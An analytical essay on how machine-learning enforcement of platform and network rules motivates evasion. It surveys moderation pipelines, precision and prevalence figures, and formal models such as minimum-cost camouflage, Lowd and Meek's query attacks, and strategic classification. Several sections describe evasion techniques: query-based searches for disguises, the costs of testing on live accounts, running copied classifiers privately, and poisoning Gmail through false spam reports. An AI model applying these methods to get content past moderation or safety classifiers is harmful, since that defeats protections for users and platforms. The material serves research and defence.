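# Why machine learning that enforces platform and network rules gives people a motive to evade it

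## How platforms and networks use machine learning to enforce rules

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules and acting on what breaks them. Large social platforms receive far more posts than people could look at, so software does most of the checking. Between April and June 2026, users published more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok, and the company removed about 188.3 million of them, roughly 0.4%, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Much of the software uses machine learning. Engineers give a program many examples of scams or threats, and it extracts the common patterns, so they don't have to write out the tests themselves. Email providers and network operators use the same methods against spam, fraudulent messages, malicious programs and break-ins.

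People who profit from forbidden material, or who want to post it, have to get past this software, and some alter the material until it passes. How the software works partly determines whether machine learning gives them the motive to evade it or only changes how they do it and how hard it is.

A policy is a rule about what people may post, send or run on a platform or network. Enforcement means applying a policy, for example by blocking an upload, deleting a post or suspending an account.

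### One upload, step by step

When someone uploads a video in which a faked celebrity endorses a fraudulent investment, the platform's software first checks it against a database of material that moderators have already banned. The software compares perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints of an image, video or sound that stay similar when someone slightly alters the file. It declares a match when the difference between two hashes is small enough. Ordinary file fingerprints would miss altered copies, because changing a single pixel produces an entirely different code.

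Platforms can pool these databases. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017 and share data through it, as Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues recount in *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2023). In 2019 a terrorist who murdered more than 50 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook then shared its data about the footage with the other platforms so they could check every new upload against it.

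If the investment video matches nothing, it goes to a classifier, a model that assigns an input to a category such as allowed or banned. The classifier usually scores how strongly the video resembles the banned examples in its training data, and the system acts if the score is above a threshold. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, splits this step between two systems. Meta (2022) explained that one predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and the other determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The company can therefore change what happens at a given score without retraining the model.

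How a platform handles posts in the middle of the range matters a good deal to anyone trying to get one through. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) explains that Facebook's system may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain, and puts the post in a queue for human review when a violation is less certain. Meta said in 2024 that it ranks queued posts by the severity of the possible harm, how fast people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break a rule. A doubtful post with little potential harm and few viewers can therefore wait a long time for review, or never receive it.

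Once the video is public, users can report it, but a person may not review the report either. Where Meta's software can analyse a reported post, it acts on the report or rejects it without human involvement. Meta said it made this change because reviewers had been spending the vast majority of their time on user reports, many about trivial or plainly permitted posts. The uploader can appeal against a removal, and TikTok reinstated about 6.3 million videos after appeals in the second quarter of 2026.

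Reviewers' decisions also become new training examples for the classifier. This lets the model improve, but it also gives attackers a second way to manipulate it, through the training data.

### Matching and classification fail differently

Hash matching works only on content that someone has already found. It can catch the same video millions of times, but new footage passes until a moderator or another detector identifies it and adds its hash to the database. A known video also passes if someone alters it so much that its hash is no longer close enough to the stored one to match.

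Widening the range of images that count as a match can lead to the removal of accurate content, as Meta illustrated with three images. The first is a false headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with the same false headline and a computer's menu bar across the top. In the third, two small changes of wording make the headline true. People can easily tell the three apart, but a strict matcher misses the screenshot, and a loose one treats the accurate image as another copy and removes it too.

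A classifier can recognise a scam video that nobody has seen before because it responds to general features rather than the exact file. This also makes its mistakes harder to predict. It may flag a news report about a massacre because the report resembles a video celebrating one, or miss a threat in new slang because the threat has little in common with those in its training data. Meta's older tools had trouble with satire and changes in everyday language, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). When a hash-matching system misses a copy, adding one hash fixes the problem, but correcting a classifier requires new examples and retraining, which can cause errors in cases it used to get right.

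### What moving the threshold does

A false negative is a banned input that the system lets through, and a false positive is a permitted input that it blocks. For a given classifier, reducing one generally increases the other. For example, a platform might receive 10,000 posts in an hour, 100 of them scams, and use a classifier that scores each post from 0 to 1.

| System blocks posts scoring above | Scams blocked | False negatives | False positives |
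|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 40 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 400 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the platform rarely blocks an honest user's post, but 40 scams get through. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 lets only five scams through, but 400 honest users lose a post. False positives rise so steeply because honest posts outnumber scams by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among honest posts affects many users.

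With human reviewers, the platform doesn't have to rely on a single threshold. It could block posts automatically above 0.95 and send those between 0.50 and 0.95 to reviewers, who would then have 430 posts an hour to read, 35 of them scams. A scammer whose post would score 0.97 must get it below 0.95 to escape the automatic block, and below 0.50 to escape review as well. If the platform cuts its review staff, it has to decide more of those 430 posts by score alone.

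If TikTok's systems wrongly blocked one permitted video in a thousand, they would make about 42 million mistakes in a quarter.

Meta publishes a measure of this kind of error called enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the middle of 2026 it averaged about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). A software bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a brief part of late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

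Precision doesn't count false negatives, so a company can raise it by removing less. In the invented example, the strictest setting has a precision of 92% but misses 40 of the 100 scams. To account for missed violations, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating material. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, a drop that Meta credits to large language models. But prevalence depends on reviewers' labels, so it doesn't include violating content that fools the reviewers too. Meta has attributed some earlier rises in prevalence largely to changes in how it trained these reviewers.

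### Spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detection

Networks run the same two kinds of check on different material. Spam filters score incoming email. Phishing detectors look for messages and websites that imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money, and malware detectors examine files for malicious code. Intrusion detection systems watch network traffic or machine activity for signs of a break-in. All of them can match an input against signatures of known attacks or use a learned model to judge something new. Some models learn only what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. Google had such an anomaly detector on its cloud service in 2017, when a surge in the price of bitcoin attracted people who used stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Bursztein (2018) reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that the detector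 exposed them because a machine's resource use shifts drastically when it begins to mine. Gmail's spam defence at the time combined a sender-reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other components.

### The vocabulary of evasion

Evasion means changing an input so that an enforcement system wrongly lets it through. Every successful evasion produces a false negative, but classifiers also miss violations that nobody tried to hide. A classifier may miss a threat because it was written in a dialect that was rare in the training data, and the writer may not have been thinking about the classifier at all. Bursztein makes a related distinction between variations of a known attack engineered to avoid a classifier and wholly new kinds of attack. A new kind of attack may get through because the training data contained nothing like it. An outside observer may not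 be able to tell these cases apart.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. It may involve invisible changes, such as small alterations to a photograph's pixels, but the changes can also be in plain view. Bursztein describes a case from Gmail in which a spammer added a section full of reputable web domains to each message, hidden from recipients, to make the message look legitimate to the filter.

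A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can calculate which changes will lower the score, while a black-box attacker sees only the system's decisions. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) treat the black-box case as the realistic one for social platforms, where somebody with an ordinary account submits a post and learns whether it went through, and sometimes a confidence score. An attacker who collects enough answers to these test submissions, called queries, can narrow the gap between the two cases by training a copy of the model and studying it at leisure. Bursztein lists spam filters among the models that people may want to steal this way.

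Poisoning corrupts a model's training data so that the model itself changes and later inputs get through unaltered, whereas evasion gets a single input past an unchanged model. Gmail learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam, and spammers have exploited this by reporting large amounts of their own spam as legitimate. Bursztein counted at least four large malicious attempts of this sort between late November 2017 and early 2018. False reports can also be used to get an innocent rival's content taken down, which is more an attack on honest users than a means of evasion.

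### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Facebook had used automated systems first against spam for years before 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic led to wider use of this approach. In August 2020, when most reviewers were working remotely, King and Gotimer wrote that Facebook would use automated systems first for all types of violation. York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that many platforms were rapidly adopting automated moderation one month into the pandemic.

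People do little of TikTok's routine moderation, according to the company's figures. IT-Online reports that automated systems detected and took down 152.6 million of the 175.3 million videos TikTok removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 (87%), and 178.0 million of 184.0 million in the first quarter of 2026 (97%). allAfrica gives a figure of 97.4% for the second quarter, but this covers detection, and software may not have made the final decision in every case. In the EU, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights. In November 2026 the company was cutting human moderators as it moved to AI-first moderation, Elton reported in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

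All these percentages are shares of what TikTok caught. They don't count banned videos that got past both the software and human reviewers, so a high rate of automation doesn't indicate how often evasion succeeds.

The models used for enforcement are also changing. Many recent text classifiers are based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers adapt to one narrow task, such as labelling comments as toxic or harmless. Large language models are far bigger and more general. An operator can give one a policy in ordinary words and a post, then ask whether the post complies, and the model can use more context than a narrow classifier has. Yang and colleagues listed both types among current automated moderators and found that both can fail under attack.

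Meta has said the most about the switch to language models. In December 2025 it reported that in one test the latest models had outperformed both its existing automation and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy such systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Those vendors include Accenture, which has supplied human moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered around 80 languages. In early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a model takes over only after it has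 consistently beaten the existing systems in every test. People still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

Heise online, citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and that the company aimed to have AI handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the same Financial Times report, dates this replacement to 2025. That date is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement in March 2026 that it was only beginning to deploy the more advanced systems.

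Meta and some of its staff disagree about the results. In the company's tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. But according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave up, while some of the remaining teams have only half their former staff. Both accounts can be true, because systems that do better on average can still fail badly in particular languages or on particular subjects. An average over everyday posts also doesn't show how well a model handles posts designed to fool it. Meta expects its new systems to do well on those too, and it lists areas where adversaries constantly change their tactics, such as drug sales and scams, among the work it considers better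 suited to AI than to people.

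## The argument from incentives and its formal models

The argument that automated enforcement gives people a motive to evade it has five premises. A policy keeps somebody from something they value. A model decides whether to enforce the policy based on an input, such as a post or an email. The person who wants the forbidden thing controls that input. What the person stands to gain outweighs the effort and expense of altering the input. The consequences of failure are mild enough that the person can try again. If all five hold, someone who cares only about the payoff will keep altering the input until it passes.

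### What happens when a premise fails

People have no reason to evade a policy if they gain nothing from what it forbids, even if the model enforcing it is easy to fool. They must also gain more from the forbidden version than from a permitted one, because a seller who does just as well with a permitted advertisement will post that one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that defenders often use statistical malware detectors where attackers have little money to gain by beating them, for example against familiar malware from unsophisticated authors.

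Some systems base their decisions on more than the input itself. Gmail's sender-reputation system, for example, could count an address's bad record against a well-disguised message. A spammer then has to put effort into getting new addresses as well as into wording.

People also control some parts of an input better than others, and an evader gains nothing by changing the part that earns the money. A malware author writes the whole program, but the program still has to do its damage. The cryptocurrency miners on Google's cloud couldn't avoid using the processors heavily.

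If altering the input takes more effort or money than the result is worth, the person can post the unaltered version and hope it gets through, give up, or look for a route that avoids the model. Gilmer and colleagues give an example from outside moderation. An attacker could spend a long time designing a subtle change to a stop sign that makes self-driving cars misread it, but knocking the sign over is easier and always works.

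The last premise is that people can learn to evade the system by trial and error. *EvoHarmBench* (2026), a test of text moderation, describes users who rewrite and resubmit a blocked post, then try again if the system still blocks it. Someone who loses an account with each failure can't do this for long. Evasion may still continue, because people can copy a disguise that already works for someone else.

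### Early statements

Lowd and Meek (2005) wrote in *Adversarial Learning* that the incentive to defeat classifiers increases as they become more widely deployed. They didn't measure the incentive, but they pointed to junk mailers who padded their messages with unrelated words, sentences and paragraphs to make them look legitimate to spam filters.

A year later, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) asked whether adding machine learning to a system makes it more vulnerable. Its main example was intrusion detection. Experts had traditionally written detection rules by hand, but these often missed new kinds of attack, so researchers were turning to machine learning. Barreno and colleagues worried that an attacker who understood the learning method could use that knowledge to get past it. They classified the possible attacks and some defences, took the attacker's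 motive for granted, and left their title question open.

By 2011 some of the same researchers thought there was enough evidence to say that sophisticated adversaries knew about the use of machine learning and frequently tried to break the assumptions behind it (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). Most of the real spammer attacks these researchers knew of were disguises, in which the sender obscured the suspicious content or added innocent content.

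Nicolas Papernot, then a doctoral fellow at Pennsylvania State University, later defined an adversarial setting in Route Fifty's *Machines learning evolves, and hackers stand to gain* as "any setting where the adversary has an incentive", financial or otherwise, to make a machine-learning algorithm misbehave. On this definition, the incentive comes from the setting in which a model is used. A model that sorts holiday photographs could have no adversary until a platform uses it to block advertisements.

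### When a disguise is worth its cost

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) expresses the spammer's decision as a formula. The filter in the paper uses naive Bayes, a simple method that gives each word a weight according to how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail. It adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Each change the spammer can make to the message has a cost, and the spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the message below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues call this set the minimum cost camouflage, or MCC.

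Let W(x, MCC(x)) be the cost of turning message x into its cheapest disguise, and let ΔU be how much better off the spammer is when the filter passes a message than when it blocks it. The spammer's best strategy is then:

*send MCC(x) if the filter would block x and W(x, MCC(x)) < ΔU; otherwise send x unchanged*

The cost W includes lost sales as well as the work of editing. Spammers won't edit a message so heavily that it stops selling the product, even if the edited version is certain to arrive.

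Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They gave a simulated spammer 20 points for each message that got through and subtracted 1 point for each added word, which allowed up to 20 extra words per message. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 when the spammer changed nothing and all 481 when the spammer added words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

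They also built a filter designed to detect disguised spam. For each incoming message, it estimates how likely it is that a spammer altered a different message to produce it. It missed 93 spam messages disguised with added words and 164 disguised with synonyms. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages, because a message that looks like undisguised spam probably didn't come from a spammer who knows how to disguise it.

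When spammers and the filter took turns adapting, they never reached a stable state. Spammers added innocent-looking words, the retrained filter stopped treating those words as innocent, spammers dropped them, and the filter went back to treating them as innocent. Its performance alternated between two levels. Retraining therefore changed which disguise worked best, but spammers still had a reason to use one.

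These results come from a simulated spammer who knows every weight in the filter and every payoff. Real spammers know much less, so the results are closer to an upper limit on the damage than to a forecast.

### A worked example

Real posters are also unsure whether a post will pass, and they may lose something if it doesn't. Both can go into the calculation. If p is the chance that a post stays up, V is what it is worth if it does, k is the cost of altering it and D is what the poster loses on detection, then:

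*expected gain = p × V − k − (1 − p) × D*

Suppose a scam post is worth $10 to the scammer if it stays up, and the classifier passes it 2% of the time. Altering the post costs $0.20 and raises its chance of passing to 30%, but halves its value because some victims no longer understand it.

| | Post it unaltered | Alter it and post | Don't post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying up | 2% | 30% | – |
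| Value if it stays up | $10.00 | $5.00 | – |
| Cost of altering | $0.00 | $0.20 | – |
| Expected gain if detection costs nothing | $0.20 | $1.30 | $0.00 |
| Expected gain if each detection costs a $5 account | −$4.70 | −$2.20 | $0.00 |

If being caught costs the scammer nothing, altering the post raises the expected gain from $0.20 to $1.30, even though the altered post is a worse advertisement and is still caught 70% of the time. If the platform closes the account after each detection and a new one costs $5, both versions lose money on average, so the scammer does best not to post.

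As a side effect, the penalty raises the advantage of altering a post over leaving it unchanged from $1.10 to $2.50, because altered posts use up fewer accounts. A scammer with a supply of free accounts will ignore the penalty, but someone determined to post despite it, perhaps for political reasons, now has a stronger motive to disguise the post.

Scammers also have a motive to alter their posts only if the filter usually stops unaltered ones and often misses altered ones. Suppose again that detection costs nothing. If the classifier passed 60% of unaltered scams, each would earn $6.00 on average, while an altered one could earn at most $4.80. If the classifier caught 97% of altered scams, each would lose five cents on average.

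### What it costs to find a disguise

The scammer in the example already knows an alteration that works 30% of the time. Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume perfect knowledge of the filter and asked how an attacker could find such an alteration by testing.

They defined the cost of a message x by how far it departs from b, the message that the spammer would most like to send:

*a(x) = a₁|x₁ − b₁| + a₂|x₂ − b₂| + …*

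Each term covers one feature, such as whether a particular word appears, and each aᵢ is the price of changing that feature. Removing a product's name would normally cost more than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the cost of the cheapest message that passes:

*MAC = the smallest a(x) among all messages x that the filter lets through*

If the MAC is less than the gain from getting a message through, Dalvi and colleagues' condition holds and the attacker benefits from disguising the message. But the attacker still has to find a suitable disguise, and learns from each query only whether that one message passed.

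Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can feasibly find a disguise by querying a linear filter, which adds up weighted features as naive Bayes does. If every feature is a yes or no and all changes are equally costly to the attacker, the attacker can always find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries grows as a fixed power of the number of features, rather than exponentially. They also proved that determining whether a given word affects the filter's decisions at all can belong to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Attackers can therefore find a disguise within twice the minimum without working out how the filter makes its decisions.

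They tried the method on two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which sets the weights differently. The simulated attacker could change words from one of three lists.

| Words the attacker could change | Naive Bayes: words changed | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words changed | Maximum entropy: queries |
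|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 | 12 | 9,000 |

These medians exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a single word that changed the filter's decision. In the remaining runs, more than half the disguises had a cost within 17% of the minimum.

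Nine thousand queries would be excessive for one message but worthwhile for a large campaign. Suppose the scammer in the worked example would have to spend $500 to find the alteration, and detection costs the scammer nothing. The alteration adds $1.10 to the expected gain of each post, so the scammer recovers the cost of the search after 455 posts. This helps explain Lowd and Meek's remark about wide deployment, because a scammer gains more from an alteration when the same filter protects more inboxes.

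The spammer in their scenario sends test messages to an account of their own behind the same filter, and a blocked message costs almost nothing. An upload to a social platform is different. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should stop counting all queries as equal and use this formula instead:

*cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged)*

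Uploading an image takes very little effort, since Facebook lets a user upload 1,000 in one album, but a user can lose the account if an image is flagged. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) works through the case of X, where an account may post up to 2,400 times a day but faces suspension after about 5 to 10 violations. Standard automated searches for an adversarial image get about half their queries flagged, so with a limit of ten violations an account would last about 20 posts, and 9,000 queries would use up 450 accounts.

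Attackers can buy more accounts, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge, so the price of an account limits how much testing they can afford. Sending many queries also attracts attention, and according to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders. Attackers avoid both problems if they can test somewhere else. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that when many organisations use the same public classifier, anyone can run it privately and check that an attack will pass before launching it.

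The premise that attackers lose little when an attempt fails holds well for email and for any classifier they can copy. It is much weaker for someone who has to test on a live platform with an account worth keeping, because they can risk a few manual rewrites but not an automated search.

### When everyone responds to the classifier

The spammers in these models are the only people who change their messages. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, consider anyone who wants a favourable decision, including people who deserve one. They call the designer of the classifier Jury and the person it judges Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which returns +1 for accepted and −1 for rejected. Contestant starts with input x, can change it to y at cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises:

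*f(y) − c(x, y)*

Contestant gains 2 when a classification changes from −1 to +1, so it changes a rejected input only if an acceptable version costs less than 2, and never changes one that Jury already accepts. This is the condition that Dalvi and colleagues derived, with the gain fixed at 2. But Jury knows in advance how Contestant will respond, and tries to classify each input correctly as it was before any change.

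Jury's best reply is often to set a stricter threshold. Suppose honest reviewers on a review site have more than 100 followers and spammers have fewer. Getting a review published is worth the price of 50 extra followers. If the site publishes a threshold of 100, every spammer with more than 50 followers buys the rest. If it sets the threshold at 150, reaching it is worth paying for only if a reviewer started with more than 100, so the site accepts all the honest reviewers and no spammers. But an honest reviewer with 110 followers now has to acquire 40 more.

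*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) is about that side effect. Making a classifier more robust against gaming also widens the gap between the burdens that disadvantaged and advantaged groups face in getting through it. On a platform, people who write in a dialect that the classifier handles badly could be in the same position as the reviewer with 110 followers.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal classifier, provided that the cost of a change is the price of the new state minus the price of the old one, as with followers. They also proved that, for general costs, even getting close to the best classifier is computationally hard. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the restriction on costs strong and somewhat unrealistic, and allows different people to want different outcomes. *Strategic Classification from Revealed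 Preferences* (2017) drops the assumption that the designer knows people's original features and costs, so the designer must learn from their behavior. This is closer to a platform's position, since a platform rarely knows what a scammer earns.

Platforms don't publish their classifiers, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot about a classifier from its decisions.

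They tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them labelled as spam. They penalised the simulated spammer ten times as much for removing a web link or phone number as for adding a word, because a spam message without contact details brings in no customers. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers could make only small changes, and even when the penalties built into it were partly wrong. However, the penalties were rough guesses, and no actual spammer took part.

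Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, adapted the model to social media. Their user starts with something to say, x, and feels the pull of a harmful trend, e, that brings attention. The user posts the version z with the highest value of:

*u(z) = [z · e if the filter passes z, otherwise 0] − c‖z − x‖²*

The first part is the attention the post gets. The second is a penalty for departing from what the user meant to say, which grows with the square of the distance. With no filter, the user moves towards the trend until moving further would add more penalty than attention, at x + e/(2c). If a filter would block that version but allow the original message, the user stops at the nearest point the filter allows, on the edge of the permitted region. If the filter would block the original too, the user moves it to the edge if the attention is worth the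 change, and otherwise leaves it to be blocked.

In this model, a user with an acceptable message never distorts it more under moderation than they would without a filter, and often distorts it less. This complicates the claim that filters cause people to alter their posts, because users are already drawn towards harmful content and the filter limits how far they move towards it.

But someone whose post is at the edge of the permitted region may have complied by removing the harmful claim, or evaded the policy by hiding the claim where the classifier doesn't detect it. Ahmadi and colleagues can't distinguish the two, because the filter's boundary is the only definition of acceptable content in their model. On a real platform, the policy and the classifier's boundary differ, and people evade the policy by posting content that it forbids but the classifier allows.

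### Does machine learning create the motive?

The worked example doesn't depend on machine learning. A human reviewer who passed 2% of plain scams and 30% of altered ones would give the scammer the same reason to alter them. Gilmer and colleagues make this point about adversarial examples in general, noting that designed inputs can fool hand-written programs and that camouflage and disguises fool people. Dalvi and colleagues list similar contests in other fields, including aerial surveillance, where the targets use increasingly sophisticated camouflage, and web search, where site owners manipulate their pages to rise in the rankings.

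The motive to post something and the motive to alter it have different sources. The scammer wants to post because the post makes money, and would want to even if there were no policy. Without enforcement, the plain post would earn $10 and the altered one $4.80, so the scammer would have no reason to alter it. Enforcement creates that reason, whether a person, a word list or a neural network does the checking. The method of enforcement affects which alterations work and what they cost.

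The early history of spam filtering fits the argument from incentives. According to Dalvi and colleagues, naive Bayes filters did well at first, until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones. When engineers modified the filters to detect those tricks, the spammers, whose goal had not changed, adopted new ones.

Still, automated enforcement makes a disguise more rewarding to find and easier to search for. One human reviewer may pass a disguise that the next would stop, so a spammer who gets a message past a human team has learned little about the next attempt. A classifier that passes a message once will usually pass identical copies to every account it protects until its operator retrains it. Software also responds immediately at any hour, so the spammer can test disguises quickly. But a hand-written filter is just as consistent and quick, so these incentives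 come from automation rather than from learning.

Blind spots are more plausibly something that learning adds. People who write a word list know what is on it and can often guess how others will get round it, but nobody writes down what a neural network responds to. Gilmer and colleagues say that learned functions may fail in counterintuitive ways that don't follow the historical patterns of human or software failures, and that measuring errors on ordinary test data won't necessarily reveal them. Papernot's explanation is that developers train models to do well on average, whereas security depends on the worst case. Tudor Dumitras of the University of Maryland told Route Fifty that a model may rely on accidental features of its training data without its users realising. An evader who stumbles on such a feature gets a disguise that might take almost no effort and look ridiculous to a human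 reviewer.

Machine learning also makes some evasion harder, because a classifier can catch new variants that a word list would miss. Replacing a word list with a good classifier may therefore make the obvious disguises useless and leave stranger ones that take more effort to find. Researchers would have to measure whether evasion takes less effort overall, because they can't derive it from the formal models.

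Classifiers can also give a motive to people whose posts break no rule. If a classifier keeps blocking a support group's posts about self-harm, its members have a reason to change their wording even though the policy allows what they say. Their motive comes entirely from the system's mistakes. Changing the wording isn't evasion in the strict sense, because the system should let the posts through. Roughly one in ten of Meta's removals was a mistake in late 2025, so a fair number of people may be in this position. Crude word lists make the same kind of mistake, and may make more of them.

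Hardt and colleagues and Gilmer and colleagues compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Hardt and colleagues illustrate it with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if schools selected pupils by counting books, parents would buy an attic full of books that nobody would read. A classifier's score similarly stands in for the judgement that a post breaks the rules, and people who want to post forbidden material try to lower the score. The comparison explains how a filter can do well in testing and badly after its release. It also counts against blaming machine learning in particular, because an admissions officer who counted books by hand would give parents the same motive to buy them.

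The law is too strong if taken literally. Hardt and colleagues show that a classifier can stay accurate after the public can inspect it, even though they say the law suggests its accuracy would vanish. Measures that are hard to fake stay useful even when everybody knows about them. For example, a spammer can easily add words to a message, but can't remove the phone number without losing the customers who would have called it.

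Whether machine learning creates the motive to alter posts therefore depends on what a platform would do without it. If the platform would use a team of reviewers or a list of banned words instead, people already have that motive, and machine learning changes which disguises they use and how much effort they take. But without software to check videos on a platform the size of TikTok, nobody would look at most of them before the public did, and their makers could usually post what they liked undisguised. Machine learning gives people a new reason to disguise their posts when it lets a platform enforce a policy it previously couldn't.

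## What an evader must keep and what can change

The payload is the part of an input that must survive alteration for the attacker to gain, such as a scam's contact details, a recognisable scene or working malicious code. The attacker can change everything else, as long as viewers put up with the changes. Disguising a post takes effort and can also lose a scammer customers. How many depends on who sees the altered post and what they want from it.

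Gilmer and colleagues believed that research on adversarial examples had adopted a restriction that real attackers don't face. Papers on defences usually assumed that the attacker takes an image the model classifies correctly and alters it very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues therefore asked what attackers on real systems have to preserve, and described five kinds of input that an attacker might be free to submit.

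| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | They found no compelling one |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras and guards |
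| Input with a required payload | Anything that carries the payload | Spam, malware, offensive posts by trolls |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever will unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirate has to start from one particular match, while a troll can start from any offensive picture and so needs much less disguise. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of banned images, and its mistakes on different images are independent. A troll who is happy to post any of ten banned pictures has an 89% chance that at least one passes unaltered. Someone who has to post one particular picture has a 20% chance, and has to alter the picture if it is caught.

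Gilmer and colleagues call this tactic of submitting ordinary examples and hoping for a mistake the "test set attack", after the examples developers use to measure a model's errors. It makes evasion harder to count. The troll deliberately got past the classifier without altering the picture, so an observer who finds it online can't tell that the troll tried nine others first.

Unconstrained inputs hardly matter for content moderation, because someone who wants to break a policy has to post something that the policy forbids.

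### Who sees the result

People who watch a pirated pay-per-view match are the pirate's accomplices. They want to see the fight without paying, so they accept odd cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. The pirate can therefore distort the picture as long as they can still enjoy the match. Gilmer and colleagues note that pirates were already making large, obvious changes of this kind. Customers for distorted pornographic advertisements are also accomplices.

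Someone who posts intimate images to harass a person also has to keep that person clearly recognisable, but can make other changes, even obvious ones. Gilmer and colleagues describe the viewer here as a neutral third party, who neither helps the harasser nor tries to stop them. Such viewers have less reason than a boxing fan to put up with a bad picture, and some may report the image.

Trolls want to get objectionable content of any kind onto a service. Most viewers don't want to see it, but that doesn't much limit how far a troll can distort it. The troll wants viewers to recognise the content, so even large, obvious changes are fine if it still offends. The risk for the troll is that viewers will report the post, and Gilmer and colleagues consider the timing of those reports crucial.

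Most recipients of spam also oppose the spammer, who needs only a few of them to buy something. Spammers have misspelled the words that filters associate with spam, though any reader can see the misspellings. They have also put advertisements in images made from scratch, which recipients can't compare with an original. A scammer who imitates a bank has less freedom to change the message, because one that looks wrong may put off the people it is meant to deceive.

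Malware often has no human viewer. Its author can rewrite the code in any way that keeps it working, and sophisticated authors already produce viruses whose code differs from copy to copy. The attacker cares how different the new version looks from the old one only where it affects detection.

### Why invisible changes are seldom necessary

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that someone would want to attack and could attack only by changing an input in a way people couldn't notice. They found many cases in which subtlety would help, because the attacker might be able to deny having done anything or use the same trick for longer before anyone noticed. But none of these cases required invisibility, since the attacker could instead make a visible change or start from a different input.

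They also examined the examples other researchers had used to justify the restriction. One was a driver who alters a number plate almost invisibly so that traffic cameras misread it. Anyone wrongly fined as a result can appeal, and a human who looks at the photograph will read the plate correctly. The driver would do better to obscure the plate from people too. Another was a cheque altered so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who looked at the image would see the real amount and reverse the payment, so an ordinary forgery might work better.

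The same reasoning applies to moderation. Invisible changes to a banned picture protect it from the software, but if users report it, a human reviewer still sees the banned picture.

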